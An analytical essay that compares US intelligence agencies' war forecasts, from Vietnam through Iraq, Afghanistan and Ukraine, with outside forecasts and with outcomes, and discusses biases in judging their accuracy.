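The 1967 dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam, the last of three episodes in Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, shows how much a count can depend on definitions. Both sides had much the same secret evidence. The US military command in Saigon put the enemy's strength at about 300,000, while some CIA analysts, working from captured documents, thought it was closer to half a million because they included part-time village militia who laid mines and set traps. Commanders worried that a higher total would persuade reporters that the US had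 made no progress. In November the agencies compromised on 223,000 to 248,000 and left out the militia. Eleven weeks later the communists launched the Tet offensive, attacking more than a hundred towns and cities. They lost heavily, but the scale of the attack shocked Americans, whose leaders had just told them that the enemy was weakening.

In September 1967 Helms privately sent Johnson a CIA paper on what would follow if the US lost. It forecast that defeat would be costly, but that the damage would be more limited and easier to control than most people in the debate had assumed. Communists took power in South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975, but contrary to the popular domino theory, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia did not follow. The forecast was good, but hardly anyone saw it, so it played no part in the public argument about whether to stay.

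The agencies did worse on the war's final months. In an estimate of 23 December 1974, they judged that North Vietnam would probably not launch an all-out offensive in the first half of 1975 and was more likely to aim for 1976. North Vietnam's leaders were meeting in Hanoi that week, and they settled on a two-year plan to win in 1976, with an option to move faster if a chance arose. The estimate was therefore close to their plan. But when northern troops took a town in the Central Highlands in March, South Vietnam's president ordered a hasty retreat that turned into a rout, and Saigon fell on 30 April 1975. The agencies could not have learned how fast the South Vietnamese army would collapse even from a copy of the plan, because North Vietnam's leaders didn't know either.

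Outsiders reached similar conclusions about the Vietnam War without access to secret intelligence. The columnist Walter Lippmann was warning by 1950 that fighting on the Asian mainland would not stop communism there, and in the 1960s he called American policy a path to a quagmire. The CIA's secret papers would have given a reader a much better forecast than the generals' public statements, but perhaps not a much better one than Lippmann's columns.

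### Afghanistan after the Soviet withdrawal

In March 1987, when the Soviet Union was considering how to leave Afghanistan, the CIA paper *Afghanistan* (1987) considered withdrawals lasting six, twelve and eighteen months and judged that the communist government in Kabul would not survive any of them. In a 1988 special estimate, whose text appears in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*, the whole intelligence community wrote that Mohammad Najibullah's government would "not long survive" the end of the withdrawal, even if Soviet aid continued, and might fall sooner.

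The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan on 15 February 1989. Najibullah stayed in power for more than three years, until April 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The same estimate forecast the Soviet withdrawal well. The agencies thought that the Soviet leaders meant to leave, would probably do so quickly, and had perhaps less than a one-in-five chance of delaying or reversing course. A few men in Moscow had largely made that decision already, whereas the Kabul government's survival depended on whether Najibullah's officers would stay loyal, whether his enemies could cooperate and how long Moscow would pay. The CIA had unusually good access to the mujahideen, the rebels fighting Najibullah, because it was supplying them through Pakistan, but it may have known more about their weapons than about their quarrels with each other.

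Most outsiders shared the mistake. According to a late-1988 paper that the Reagan Library (2021) has put online, "most observers" expected Najibullah to fall soon after the Soviets left. James Phillips (1989), in *Afghanistan*, a Heritage Foundation report published twelve days after the last troops left, wrote of an "approaching endgame". Officials had also made their forecast public. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Fall of Afghan Regime as Soviets Leave*, a Pentagon official predicted that Najibullah would control only a small belt of territory around Kabul. It is hard to tell how many outsiders reached the conclusion independently and how many picked it up from officials.

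Zalmay Khalilzad, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, examined in 1991 why so many people had been wrong about Najibullah's regime in Afghanistan. According to The Diplomat's *Will Afghanistan Collapse When the US Withdraws* (2021), he identified several shared assumptions, including that the regime was brittle and would break apart once Soviet troops had left. Instead, the rebels failed to take the city of Jalalabad in 1989, and Soviet weapons kept arriving. *Lessons of the Soviet Withdrawal from Afghanistan* attributes Najibullah's survival partly to that aid, which helped him exploit his enemies' divisions, and dates his decline from the end of the aid after December 1991.

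The agencies corrected themselves fairly quickly. That November, in a new special estimate, the CIA's *Afghanistan* (1989), they judged that the Kabul government would probably last at least another year and could keep resisting while Soviet supplies continued. They were right, and the government fell after the supplies stopped. But they reached this judgment only after watching the war for nine months, and by then newspaper readers could see the stalemate too.

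### Yugoslavia, 1990

On 18 October 1990 the agencies issued an unusually blunt estimate, the National Foreign Intelligence Board's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990). It predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June, and by the spring of 1992 Yugoslavia had broken up.

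The record on the wars themselves is more mixed. The State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* reproduces a passage in which the agencies called a full-scale war between the republics "unlikely" but expected "intractable and bitter" violence between communities. Fighting in Croatia and then in Bosnia killed well over 100,000 people, with the Yugoslav army and the Serbian government heavily involved. Whether that was a war between republics or violence between communities depends partly on how one defines the terms, but anyone who had read only "unlikely" would have been badly unprepared. The agencies also predicted a protracted armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo. Most Kosovo Albanians instead resisted peacefully for years, and the armed revolt did not grow into a war until 1998.

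Secret sources probably added little to the estimate's main forecast about Yugoslavia. Foreign journalists and scholars had been describing the country's debts and falling living standards for a decade, and the leaders of Slovenia and Croatia were campaigning openly for more independence. The New York Times reported the estimate's main conclusion in late November 1990, so the public could soon judge it too.

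Officials still did almost nothing in response to the warning about Yugoslavia. Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles examined the reasons in the CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War*. The timing was poor, since Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and the Soviet Union was breaking up. The wording can't have helped either, because the agencies said the United States and its allies could do little to keep Yugoslavia together, which gave officials no reason to act. A forecast of how bad the violence might get, and what might limit it, would have been more useful but much harder to write.

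### The Gulf War, 1991

Before the US and its allies attacked the Iraqi army in Kuwait, many people published forecasts of American deaths. Leaked government figures prompted several outside experts to offer their own, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

| Forecaster | American deaths |
|---|---|
| Pentagon sources, as quoted by a newspaper columnist | 20,000–30,000 in two weeks |
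| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | 1,049–4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel and military historian | about 1,150 |
| John Mearsheimer, University of Chicago | fewer than 1,000 |
| Actual | just under 400, about 150 of them by direct enemy action |

The last row comes from Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, which attributes the other deaths to accidents and friendly fire. Another political scientist, Barry Posen, forecast American casualties in the thousands in November 1990, counting wounded as well as dead. Mearsheimer was closest on the war's length. He predicted in February, after three weeks of bombing, that the allies would free Kuwait in less than a week, and the ground war took 100 hours. The others made their forecasts before the bombing started, without knowing how long it would last.

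The official figures came mostly from military staffs, since estimating American losses isn't normally the intelligence agencies' job. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, an Army study by Major Aaron Anderson, found that planners at Third Army greatly overestimated both casualties and the length of the war. Anderson contrasts their method, which relied on the Army's fighting doctrine, with Dupuy's use of statistics from past battles. A planner who must decide how many hospital beds to send has good reason to guess high, because running out of beds is much worse than having spare ones. Such a figure is a poor guide to what will probably happen, but newspaper readers took it as a forecast.

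Dupuy's reputation for accuracy depends on which estimates his is compared with. His figure was far better than the Pentagon's, but he still predicted nearly eight times as many combat deaths as occurred, and Epstein's lowest figure was slightly closer. The praise also comes partly from the institute that bears his name, though its *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) is fair to credit him with taking a risk by making such a public prediction.

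Nearly everyone's estimates for the Gulf War were too high, and for a similar reason. Epstein told the Los Angeles Times (1991) afterwards that "the Iraqis didn't resist", and his model worked only if both armies fought. US officials said that Iraq had more than 500,000 troops in and around Kuwait. A survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the war put the number at about 336,000 when the bombing began and little more than 200,000 by the ground attack, after many had deserted. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Perfect Enemy* that even accounts written after the victory paid almost no attention to Iraqi morale.

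Outside forecasts can also be dishonest. Edward Luttwak, a strategist at a Washington think tank, had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. In the Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991), he said he had never meant to give his real forecast. He had wanted the military to rely on air power, and said an advocate makes forecasts only when they help his case.

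### Why famous cases mislead

The share of these six cases that the agencies got right is not a reliable measure of their accuracy. People remember forecasts of war because something dramatic followed, usually something the forecasters had missed. A newspaper column in the NSA's files lists Pearl Harbor, the North Korean invasion and the Chinese intervention among a run of damaging surprises, and the columnist notes that there had been ample warning each time. Judging how reliable such warnings were would also require the occasions when similar warnings arrived and no attack came, which columnists rarely write about.

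Suppose analysts make 100 forecasts about wars and get 80 right. Historians later write about half of the 20 failures but only one in twenty of the successes. The published studies would then cover ten failures and four successes, and a reader who relied on them would conclude that the analysts were right 29% of the time. Nobody knows the real proportions, so this bias can't simply be corrected.

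Secrecy hides some of the successes as well. Robarge introduces the 1967 case as one the CIA "can" publicly acknowledge, which suggests there are others it can't. But an agency also chooses which of its old papers to celebrate. Much of the evidence for how strongly the 1967 estimates influenced Johnson comes from Helms's recollections, and some historians think the CIA's admirers have exaggerated that influence. The account on the Defense Intelligence Agency's website makes the forecast look better than it was.

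Judging an estimate by its most famous sentence can be misleading. The paper of 12 October 1950 is notorious for its judgment about Korea, but in the same document the agencies correctly predicted that China would not invade Taiwan or Indochina that year. Those successes prove little, since most feared invasions don't happen and always predicting "no invasion" would have produced the same results. Still, leaving them out makes the paper look worse than it was, just as leaving out the sentence about interrepublic war makes the Yugoslavia estimate look better.

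Hindsight adds to the problem, because the telegrams that mattered were easy to pick out once the Chinese had attacked. Thomas Patton, who had worked on Korea as an analyst in the early 1950s, thought Rose's article unbalanced and unfair to the analysts, including those who had been wrong (*A Personal Perspective*, 2002). He had an obvious interest in defending his colleagues, but Rose did have the advantage of knowing which reports to quote.

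Outside forecasts have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. So many people made predictions about the Gulf War that somebody was bound to come fairly close, and that person is easy to pick out afterward. A reader in December 1990 had to choose among Luttwak, Epstein, Posen and Dupuy without knowing who would be right. A fair comparison needs a list of inside and outside forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

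## How good were they in Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan?

In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence community produced only three classified, coordinated assessments about the country, according to *Sometimes the CIA is Right*, an article in The National Interest by Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer who supervised two of them. All three are now at least partly public, so readers can judge nearly the whole record rather than a few memorable estimates. The October 2002 estimate, on Iraq's banned weapons, was badly wrong. The two January 2003 assessments, on Iraq and its region after Saddam Hussein's fall, were right about most of the important points.

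### Iraq's weapons

Whether Iraq possessed banned weapons was a secret, so spies should have been better placed than outsiders to find out. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, the presidential panel that investigated, called the agencies' work on the subject "a major intelligence failure".

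The CIA also hired a team of former senior intelligence officers to review the work. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, found that analysts had relied heavily on information from before UN inspectors left Iraq in late 1998. Collectors then looked for missing details about weapons programmes that everyone assumed Iraq had, and hardly anyone asked them to test the assumption. Clandestine reports also described the same source in different ways, so analysts overestimated how many people had confirmed a story.

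Miscounting sources can make analysts much too confident. Suppose one informant's report doubles the odds that a weapons programme exists. Three such independent reports would multiply the odds by eight, raising an even chance to about 89%. If analysts mistake one informant for three, they will arrive at 89% when the evidence supports only 67%.

The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, judges that every dissent recorded in the estimate proved accurate. The dissenters worked inside the same agencies and saw much the same secret reports, so access to intelligence can't explain why they were right and the majority was wrong.

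### Iraq after Saddam

The National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) covers what any new government would face in its first three to five years. Pillar started the work himself because he could see war coming, and got the State Department to act as the official customer. The table compares some of the main judgments with what followed.

| Judgment in January 2003 | What followed |
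|---|---|
| Building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent | Elections from 2005, then years of violence and political crisis |
| There was a significant chance of violence between Iraqi groups unless occupying troops prevented it | Sunni and Shia militias fought a civil war from 2006, despite the occupation |
| Iraqis would widely reject an indefinite occupation | An insurgency began within months |
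| Iraq was unlikely to split apart | It remained one state |
| Political Islam was relatively weak in Iraq | Shia Islamist parties won the elections of 2005 |
| Oil output could rise to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months if a war spared the oilfields | Output took about ten years to reach that level |

The judgment about political Islam looks better in the body of the paper than in its summary. There the analysts warned that an Islamist movement could take root if the economy recovered slowly and foreign troops stayed long, and both conditions came about. They were more plainly wrong in thinking that Sunni and Shia Iraqis had no legacy of sectarian strife. They also treated the hunt for Iraq's banned weapons as an immediate task for the new government, repeating the October mistake in an otherwise good paper.

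The second assessment covered the region, and Senate Democrats quoted parts of it in *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007). The analysts thought al-Qaeda would probably try to exploit the transition with hit-and-run attacks on American troops, and that some in Iran's government might use Shia and Kurdish contacts to stir up opposition to the US. They also expected the war to raise the threat of terrorism worldwide, and the threat to fall again within three to five years. The threat had not fallen by May 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*.

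The two papers contained little secret intelligence, or "very little sensitive reporting" in Pillar's words. Kerr and colleagues concluded that the work on post-war Iraq "rested on little hard information" and came mainly from analysts who had studied the country for years. The paper on Iraq cited academic research on Shia politics, and three outside experts reviewed the draft. It also drew on a July 2002 simulation in which specialists played Iraqi factions and foreign governments. The main lesson of the simulation was that changing Iraq's politics would take a very large American force for a long time.

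Officials paid attention to the wrong assessments. Kerr and colleagues found that officials deferred to the agencies on weapons, where classified information and technical analysis seemed to give the agencies unique expertise. They apparently paid little attention to the agencies' political analysis, which they may have thought they could do themselves.

When the Senate Intelligence Committee released the two assessments in 2007, its senior Republican, Christopher Bond, objected that the committee had highlighted only the parts that seemed important in retrospect. He had a point, because the sentence in which analysts foresaw the insurgency comes on the last page of the discussion, and they wrote only that members of the old regime "could" wage guerrilla war. "The Perfect Storm", a CIA paper of August 2002 described by In These Times, listed worst cases that included anarchy, the break-up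 of Iraq and Saddam's survival. Some of them happened, but a list of things that might go wrong isn't a forecast, and quoting only those that happened makes it look like one. The people who praise the papers most also have a stake in them, since Pillar supervised them and Kerr's team had spent their careers in the agencies.

### What outsiders expected of Iraq

In September 2002, 33 scholars paid for an advertisement in The New York Times headed *War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest* (Art, Betts and colleagues, 2002). They included Richard Betts, who had argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, and Barry Posen and John Mearsheimer, who had made forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War. The Minnesota Daily quoted their warning that war would divert resources from the campaign against al-Qaeda and increase anti-Americanism worldwide. They also argued that Iraq was a deeply divided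 society and that the United States would have to occupy and police it for many years. These warnings did not depend on secret information, and they were close to what the intelligence agencies told officials four months later.

Other outsiders expected something different. A New Republic journalist recalls, in an article on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2013), that nearly all the heads of Washington's think tanks supported the war, the exception being Carnegie's own president. Few of those supporters can have expected a decade of sectarian violence, though supporting a war isn't the same as forecasting it. The Stimson Center's *How to Build a New Iraq after Saddam* predicted that the physical repair of Iraq would be "relatively easy" because Iraqis had rebuilt quickly after earlier wars. The agencies made the same point with the same evidence, and it proved equally misleading.

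US intelligence agencies probably forecast the invasion of Iraq better than outside analysts did. Kerr and colleagues credit them with accurately analyzing how the war would develop and which Iraqi forces would fight. A week before the attack, the Royal Institute of International Affairs, a London think tank, thought the most likely outcome was a late coup that left the invaders holding most of the country but not Baghdad, according to MEED's *RIIA report says the US viewed in Arab world* (2003). There was no coup, and American troops took Baghdad in three weeks.

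### The 2007 estimate and the troop surge

*A Year and a Half Later*, from the Center for American Progress, summarises press reports that by July 2004 the agencies were offering scenarios for Iraq ranging from "tenuous" stability to civil war. President George W. Bush said the analysts were "just guessing". Their pessimism was justified, but a range that wide was unlikely to be wrong.

The next big estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *The Iraq Estimate*, came in January 2007, shortly after Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq in what became known as the surge. The agencies judged that security would keep deteriorating at the rate of late 2006 unless efforts to reverse the trend showed measurable progress within 12 to 18 months. Even if violence fell, they added, Iraqi leaders would be "hard pressed" to reach a lasting political settlement in that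 time. They thought a rapid American withdrawal would "almost certainly" make the sectarian fighting much worse.

Violence in Iraq fell sharply. In their August update, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Prospects for Iraq's Stability* (2007), the agencies reported that attacks had declined in seven of the previous nine weeks. Independent counts of civilian deaths fell from nearly 3,000 a month around the start of 2007 to well under 1,000 by mid-2008.

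Whether the estimate was right depends on how one treats its "unless". The agencies listed three developments that might turn things round, and never said the surge would fail. One was a "bottom-up approach" of equipping neighbourhood watch groups and working more directly with them. American commanders were soon paying Sunni tribesmen and former insurgents to fight al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which was much the same idea. But the agencies didn't say how likely these developments were, so a senator deciding whether to support the surge couldn't tell whether they meant one chance in ten or one in two. Their political forecast was firmer and held up better. In August they still described reconciliation as elusive, and it remained so after the violence had fallen.

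A forecast with so many conditions is easy to use selectively. On the day the main judgments became public, Bush's national security adviser offered to draw reporters' attention to "a couple aspects of it that are useful", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Stephen Hadley* (2007). Pillar had overseen the most accurate forecasts of the war, but in June 2007, after leaving the government, he wrote that the search for a winning strategy in Iraq was likely to be fruitless. Within weeks the violence was falling. How much the surge achieved in the long run is still disputed, but Pillar's good judgment about 2003 was a weak guide to the second half of 2007.

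### Libya, 2011

On 10 March 2011, three weeks into an armed revolt against Muammar Gaddafi, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper told senators that the two sides were in "kind of a stalemate". He thought "the regime will prevail" over the longer term, CBS News' *Intel chief* reported. He cited Gaddafi's better weapons and supplies, and said his view rested partly on secret intelligence about special units loyal to Gaddafi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. officials are at odds over Libya outcome*. Gaddafi lost his capital in August, and rebels killed him in October.

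It would be unfair to count this as a simple miss, because Clapper was comparing the two Libyan sides as they stood. A week later the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and on 19 March American, French and British forces began attacking Gaddafi's troops, who had reached the outskirts of Benghazi, the rebels' main city. NATO took over the operation at the end of the month. Clapper's forecast was in effect conditional on outsiders staying out. Nobody can know how the war would have gone if they had, but the advance on Benghazi suggests that he was right about a war between the two Libyan sides alone.

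To judge whether Gaddafi would survive, listeners also needed to estimate the chance of a Western intervention. Much of the evidence on that was public, and some of it came up at the same hearing. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Current and Future Worldwide Threats* (2011), the chairman said that the Arab League might endorse a no-fly zone that Saturday. Senator John McCain added that France had just recognised the rebels and quoted a general who thought American forces could impose a no-fly zone within a couple of days. Listeners could have combined Clapper's forecast with the senators' remarks and become much less sure that Gaddafi would last.

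### Iraq, 2014

American troops left Iraq in December 2011, after training and equipping its army for eight years. In June 2014 fighters from Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, captured Mosul, the country's second-largest city, from a garrison that was, on paper, many times larger. Whole Iraqi divisions collapsed within days.

The agencies foresaw Islamic State's attack better than the Iraqi army's collapse. That February the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Michael Flynn, told Congress in written testimony that the group would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria during the year. In September Clapper told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius that the agencies had underestimated Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army. He compared the error to American misjudgments of South Vietnam's forces and called the will to fight "an imponderable".

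Some of the reasons for the collapse had been on record for years. In their 2007 estimate, the agencies wrote that sectarian divisions made many Iraqi units undependable and that some had refused to serve outside their home areas. They also judged that the security forces were unlikely to survive as a non-sectarian institution if American troops left quickly. That judgment covered only the next 18 months, and the Americans stayed until 2011, so it wasn't a forecast of what happened at Mosul. But analysts knew about the weaknesses and still didn't expect so much of the army to collapse at once.

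Will to fight can also return. Many of the volunteers and regular soldiers who defended Baghdad that summer fought hard, and in 2017 Iraqi forces with American air support retook Mosul after nine months of street fighting.

### Afghanistan, 2021

In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan by September. The intelligence agencies published their annual threat survey, but most of their other forecasts of how long the Afghan government could hold out are known only from reporting by The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Reuters.

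| Date | Forecast | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The Taliban could control most of the country within two or three years if the US left without a peace deal | New York Times report, citing officials |
| April | The government would struggle to hold off the Taliban if the coalition withdrew its support (no date given) | Published text of the annual threat survey |
| 17 May | The government would fall by the end of the year | Wall Street Journal report in October, from a summary of a CIA paper |
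| June | The government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal | Wall Street Journal report, citing officials |
| 10–11 August | Kabul could fall within 30 to 90 days | Washington Post and Reuters reports, citing officials |

The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, about two weeks before the last American troops left. The forecasts had generally grown gloomier, but all of them overestimated how long the Taliban would take to win. The Wall Street Journal's October report covered nearly two dozen assessments from four agencies, and none of the analysts had expected the Taliban to win while American troops were still in the country. In early summer, the Defense Intelligence Agency was more hopeful than the CIA, much as military analysts had been about Vietnam.

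Officials' public remarks were more optimistic than the papers. In July Biden said that the Taliban "overrunning everything" was "highly unlikely", which would mean a 5% to 20% chance on the agencies' official scale. In August he described the Afghan forces as about 300,000 strong. The Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine's will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures* points out that this figure did not account for casualties, surrenders and desertions. After Kabul fell, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nothing he or anyone else had seen indicated a collapse "in 11 days". That was probably true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody had predicted defeat.

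Critics have simplified the forecasts too. At a hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King asked witnesses why they had predicted that the Afghan army would hold out for up to a year, according to Magnier's *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence*. Some officials had said something like that, but in May 2021 the CIA had expected the government to be gone by December, so King's version makes the agencies look more complacent than they were.

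Public forecasters also got the direction right. In January 2021 Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, compared the two sides in detail in the journal CTC Sentinel and concluded that if the US withdrew, the Taliban would have a slight military advantage that would then compound. The Long War Journal, a website run by a Washington think tank, used open sources to count the districts under Taliban control, and its total roughly tripled between the start of May and late July. Neither predicted when Kabul would fall. Anyone who followed them would have been about as well prepared in early August as an official with access to the classified papers.

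In May 2021 Zalmay Khalilzad, the American envoy who had negotiated the withdrawal agreement with the Taliban, told a House committee that predictions of a swift Taliban takeover were mistaken. He had studied why so many people wrongly expected Najibullah's government to collapse after the Soviet withdrawal in 1989, and this may have made him too skeptical of similar predictions in 2021.

SIGAR, the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, later examined why the army fell apart. In its interim report of May 2022, it said the "single most important factor" was the decision by two presidents to withdraw troops and contractors while Afghan forces could not yet sustain themselves, VOA reported. The Afghan air force depended on those contractors to keep its aircraft flying. American air strikes had already fallen from more than 7,400 in 2019 to about 1,600 in 2020, after the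 US signed its agreement with the Taliban. The US had spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan forces since 2002, according to SIGAR's final report, *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). The inspectors also blamed President Ashraf Ghani for constantly replacing commanders, and found that many soldiers thought the agreement meant the US was handing the country to the enemy.

Much of this list concerns American decisions and contractors. The Pentagon knew better than any analyst of the Taliban what would happen to Afghan helicopters once the contractors who maintained them left.

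The speed of the collapse is harder to explain from a list of weaknesses, since they had existed for years. A local commander who expected his neighbours to fight had some reason to fight too. Once he expected them to surrender, resistance was pointless, and the Taliban were offering safe passage to men who gave up. Each surrender made the next one more likely. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and almost all the others followed within nine days. An analyst who projected forward from the Taliban's pace in July would have correctly predicted their victory but expected it much too late.

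### Which questions the agencies answered well

The agencies did best on slow-moving political questions, such as whether Iraqis would accept an occupation or whether their leaders would share power. Long study of a country was enough to answer these, and Iraq scholars without security clearances did about as well. The agencies also did well on the opening campaign in 2003, where counting and watching the Iraqi army gave them an advantage over outsiders. Their worst failure, on Iraq's weapons, came on a question that secret sources could have settled. Access to secret sources helps only if the sources are recent and independent of one another, and outsiders usually can't check whether they are.

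Timing was a persistent problem. In Afghanistan, analysts foresaw the result but misjudged when it would come. In Iraq, they saw the army's weaknesses in 2007 but were unprepared for its collapse in 2014. Timing matters much more to an embassy planning an evacuation than to a voter who wants to know whether a war is worth continuing, so the same assessment can deserve different weight from different people.

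American analysts and officials also consistently overrated armies that the US had built, in South Vietnam in 1975, Iraq in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2021. This is probably partly because much of the information came from American training missions, which counted men and equipment and had an interest in reporting progress. If analysts say a US-trained army should hold for a year, there is some reason to expect it to fall sooner. But it is hard to say how much sooner, because these three armies are famous for having collapsed. El Salvador's army, which American advisers trained in the 1980s, fought its guerrillas to a draw and a peace agreement, but people seldom mention it when they discuss whether to trust such forecasts.

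## Why did US intelligence foresee the invasion of Ukraine but not its course?

In South Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, US agencies overrated armies that were about to collapse. In February 2022, six months after the fall of Kabul, they expected Russia to quickly defeat Ukraine's army, which is still fighting almost five years later. Yet they had foreseen the invasion in detail months ahead, while some of America's closest allies doubted it would happen.

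### The warning

In October 2021 intelligence officials told President Biden that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Washington Post later reported that satellite pictures, intercepted communications and human sources had revealed much of the Russian war plan. One force would approach Kyiv from the north-east and another from Belarus, while special forces hunted for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In November Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell the Kremlin that the US knew about the plan. A month later the government showed reporters an unclassified summary stating that Russia might attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops.

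Commercial satellite pictures showed the tanks but not why they were there. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so an observer with only the pictures could reasonably suspect a second bluff. The secret sources greatly reduced this uncertainty but couldn't remove it, because Putin might still have called off the attack. Until 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

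Britain shared the American view, but France and Germany were sceptical. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Zelensky and his ministers also played down the warnings until shortly before the war, partly to prevent panic and protect the economy (Merchant and Lee, *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion*, Associated Press, 2022). In a survey of international relations scholars that winter, a little over half expected Russia to use force against Ukraine within a year, about a fifth did not, and the rest weren't sure.

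France's chief of defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde after the invasion began that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. Many outside experts reasoned the same way. The Americans had evidence of what Putin was planning, so they didn't have to guess what a sensible Russian leader would do.

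### Kyiv in three days

In early February General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, reportedly told members of Congress behind closed doors that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2022), held on 10 May, Senator Angus King recalled witnesses telling senators that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks. Russian troops reached Kyiv's suburbs but failed to take the city, and they left the region by early April.

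The American forecast was close to Russia's own timetable. Burns told a House committee two weeks into the war that Putin had planned to seize Kyiv within two days. Asked in March about the forecasts for Kyiv and Ukraine's air defences, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that "we made some assumptions about his assumptions", meaning Putin's, and that these had proved badly flawed (CQ Congressional Transcripts, *Senate Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing on Worldwide Threats*, 2022). His answer suggests that having Russia's plan may have made the forecast worse. The plan was excellent evidence that Russia would attack, but it was based on the assumption that Ukraine would hardly fight.

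The agencies also knew much more about Russia than about Ukraine, because spies concentrate on adversaries and Ukraine was a friendly country. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators in May that the agencies probably had "more insight" into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one. She was answering a question about how much aid Ukraine could absorb, but the same imbalance would affect a forecast of a battle.

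Even on Russia, the agencies' knowledge was uneven. Berrier told the Senate Armed Services Committee that analysts had followed Russia's military reforms and its wars in Georgia and Syria from the outside, but had missed that the military was a "hollow force" inside, with poorly trained leaders and no proper corps of sergeants. But his predecessor, Robert Ashley, told the Associated Press that people had known about the low morale, the drinking and the lack of sergeants. He said the surprise was how badly these problems compounded one another once the army tried even simple operations. Ashley's account resembles the case of Iraq's army in 2014, whose weaknesses were also on record before it collapsed.

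Other officials told Merchant and Lee that Russia hadn't directly fought a major land war since the 1980s, so many of its claimed capabilities were untested. They also said its large arms exports had led some people to expect it to have many more missiles and aircraft ready for use than it did. Sue Gordon, formerly ODNI's second most senior official, thought analysts might have relied too much on counting Russia's equipment.

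The forecast may also have been wrong partly because the US acted on it. Burns went to Kyiv in January and told Zelensky that Russian paratroopers planned to seize Hostomel airfield, just outside the city. On the first day of the war, Ukrainian troops fought the paratroopers there and damaged the runway before Russia could fly in reinforcements. The warning, which drew on the same intelligence as the forecast, may have helped to save Kyiv. The US also lifted limits on the intelligence it shared with Ukraine, and Western weapons kept arriving.

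### What had the agencies said about the will to fight?

The heads of the agencies gave differing accounts of their own assessments. At the March hearing, Senator Tom Cotton asked whether the agencies, like Putin, had underestimated the Ukrainians and overestimated the Russian army. Haines said that the agencies had judged before the invasion that Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, and that they "did well there". She said they had done less well at predicting the Russian army's problems. Berrier, answering the same question, admitted that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

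By May Berrier was defending the agencies. He told King that the intelligence community had never assessed that the Ukrainians "lacked the will to fight", and that its doubts had concerned their capacity to fight an army as large as Russia's. King replied that it had never assessed that they did have the will either, and that the forecast of defeat within weeks was grossly wrong. Berrier answered that it was "grossly wrong but not a question of will to fight", but when King asked whether will had been an important part of the struggle, he said it had been "everything".

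The two accounts can probably both be true. Haines told the March hearing to expect a stubborn insurgency if Russia occupied the country. Analysts who expected that could also have expected Ukraine's army to lose quickly. Berrier's doubts about Ukrainian will may have been his own or his agency's, and not part of any coordinated paper. Whichever explanation is right, senators who had attended the classified briefings disagreed with the briefers about what the assessments had said, and a member of the public who hears a summary is even less likely to know.

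Berrier said in March that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because they had not been as ready as he thought they should be. But Ukraine was unready partly because its leaders were discounting the American warnings. Merchant and Lee describe a dispute over whether Ukraine should move troops from the west of the country to defend Kyiv, as the US wanted. A government that doubts an attack is coming may leave its capital exposed and still fight hard when the attack comes.

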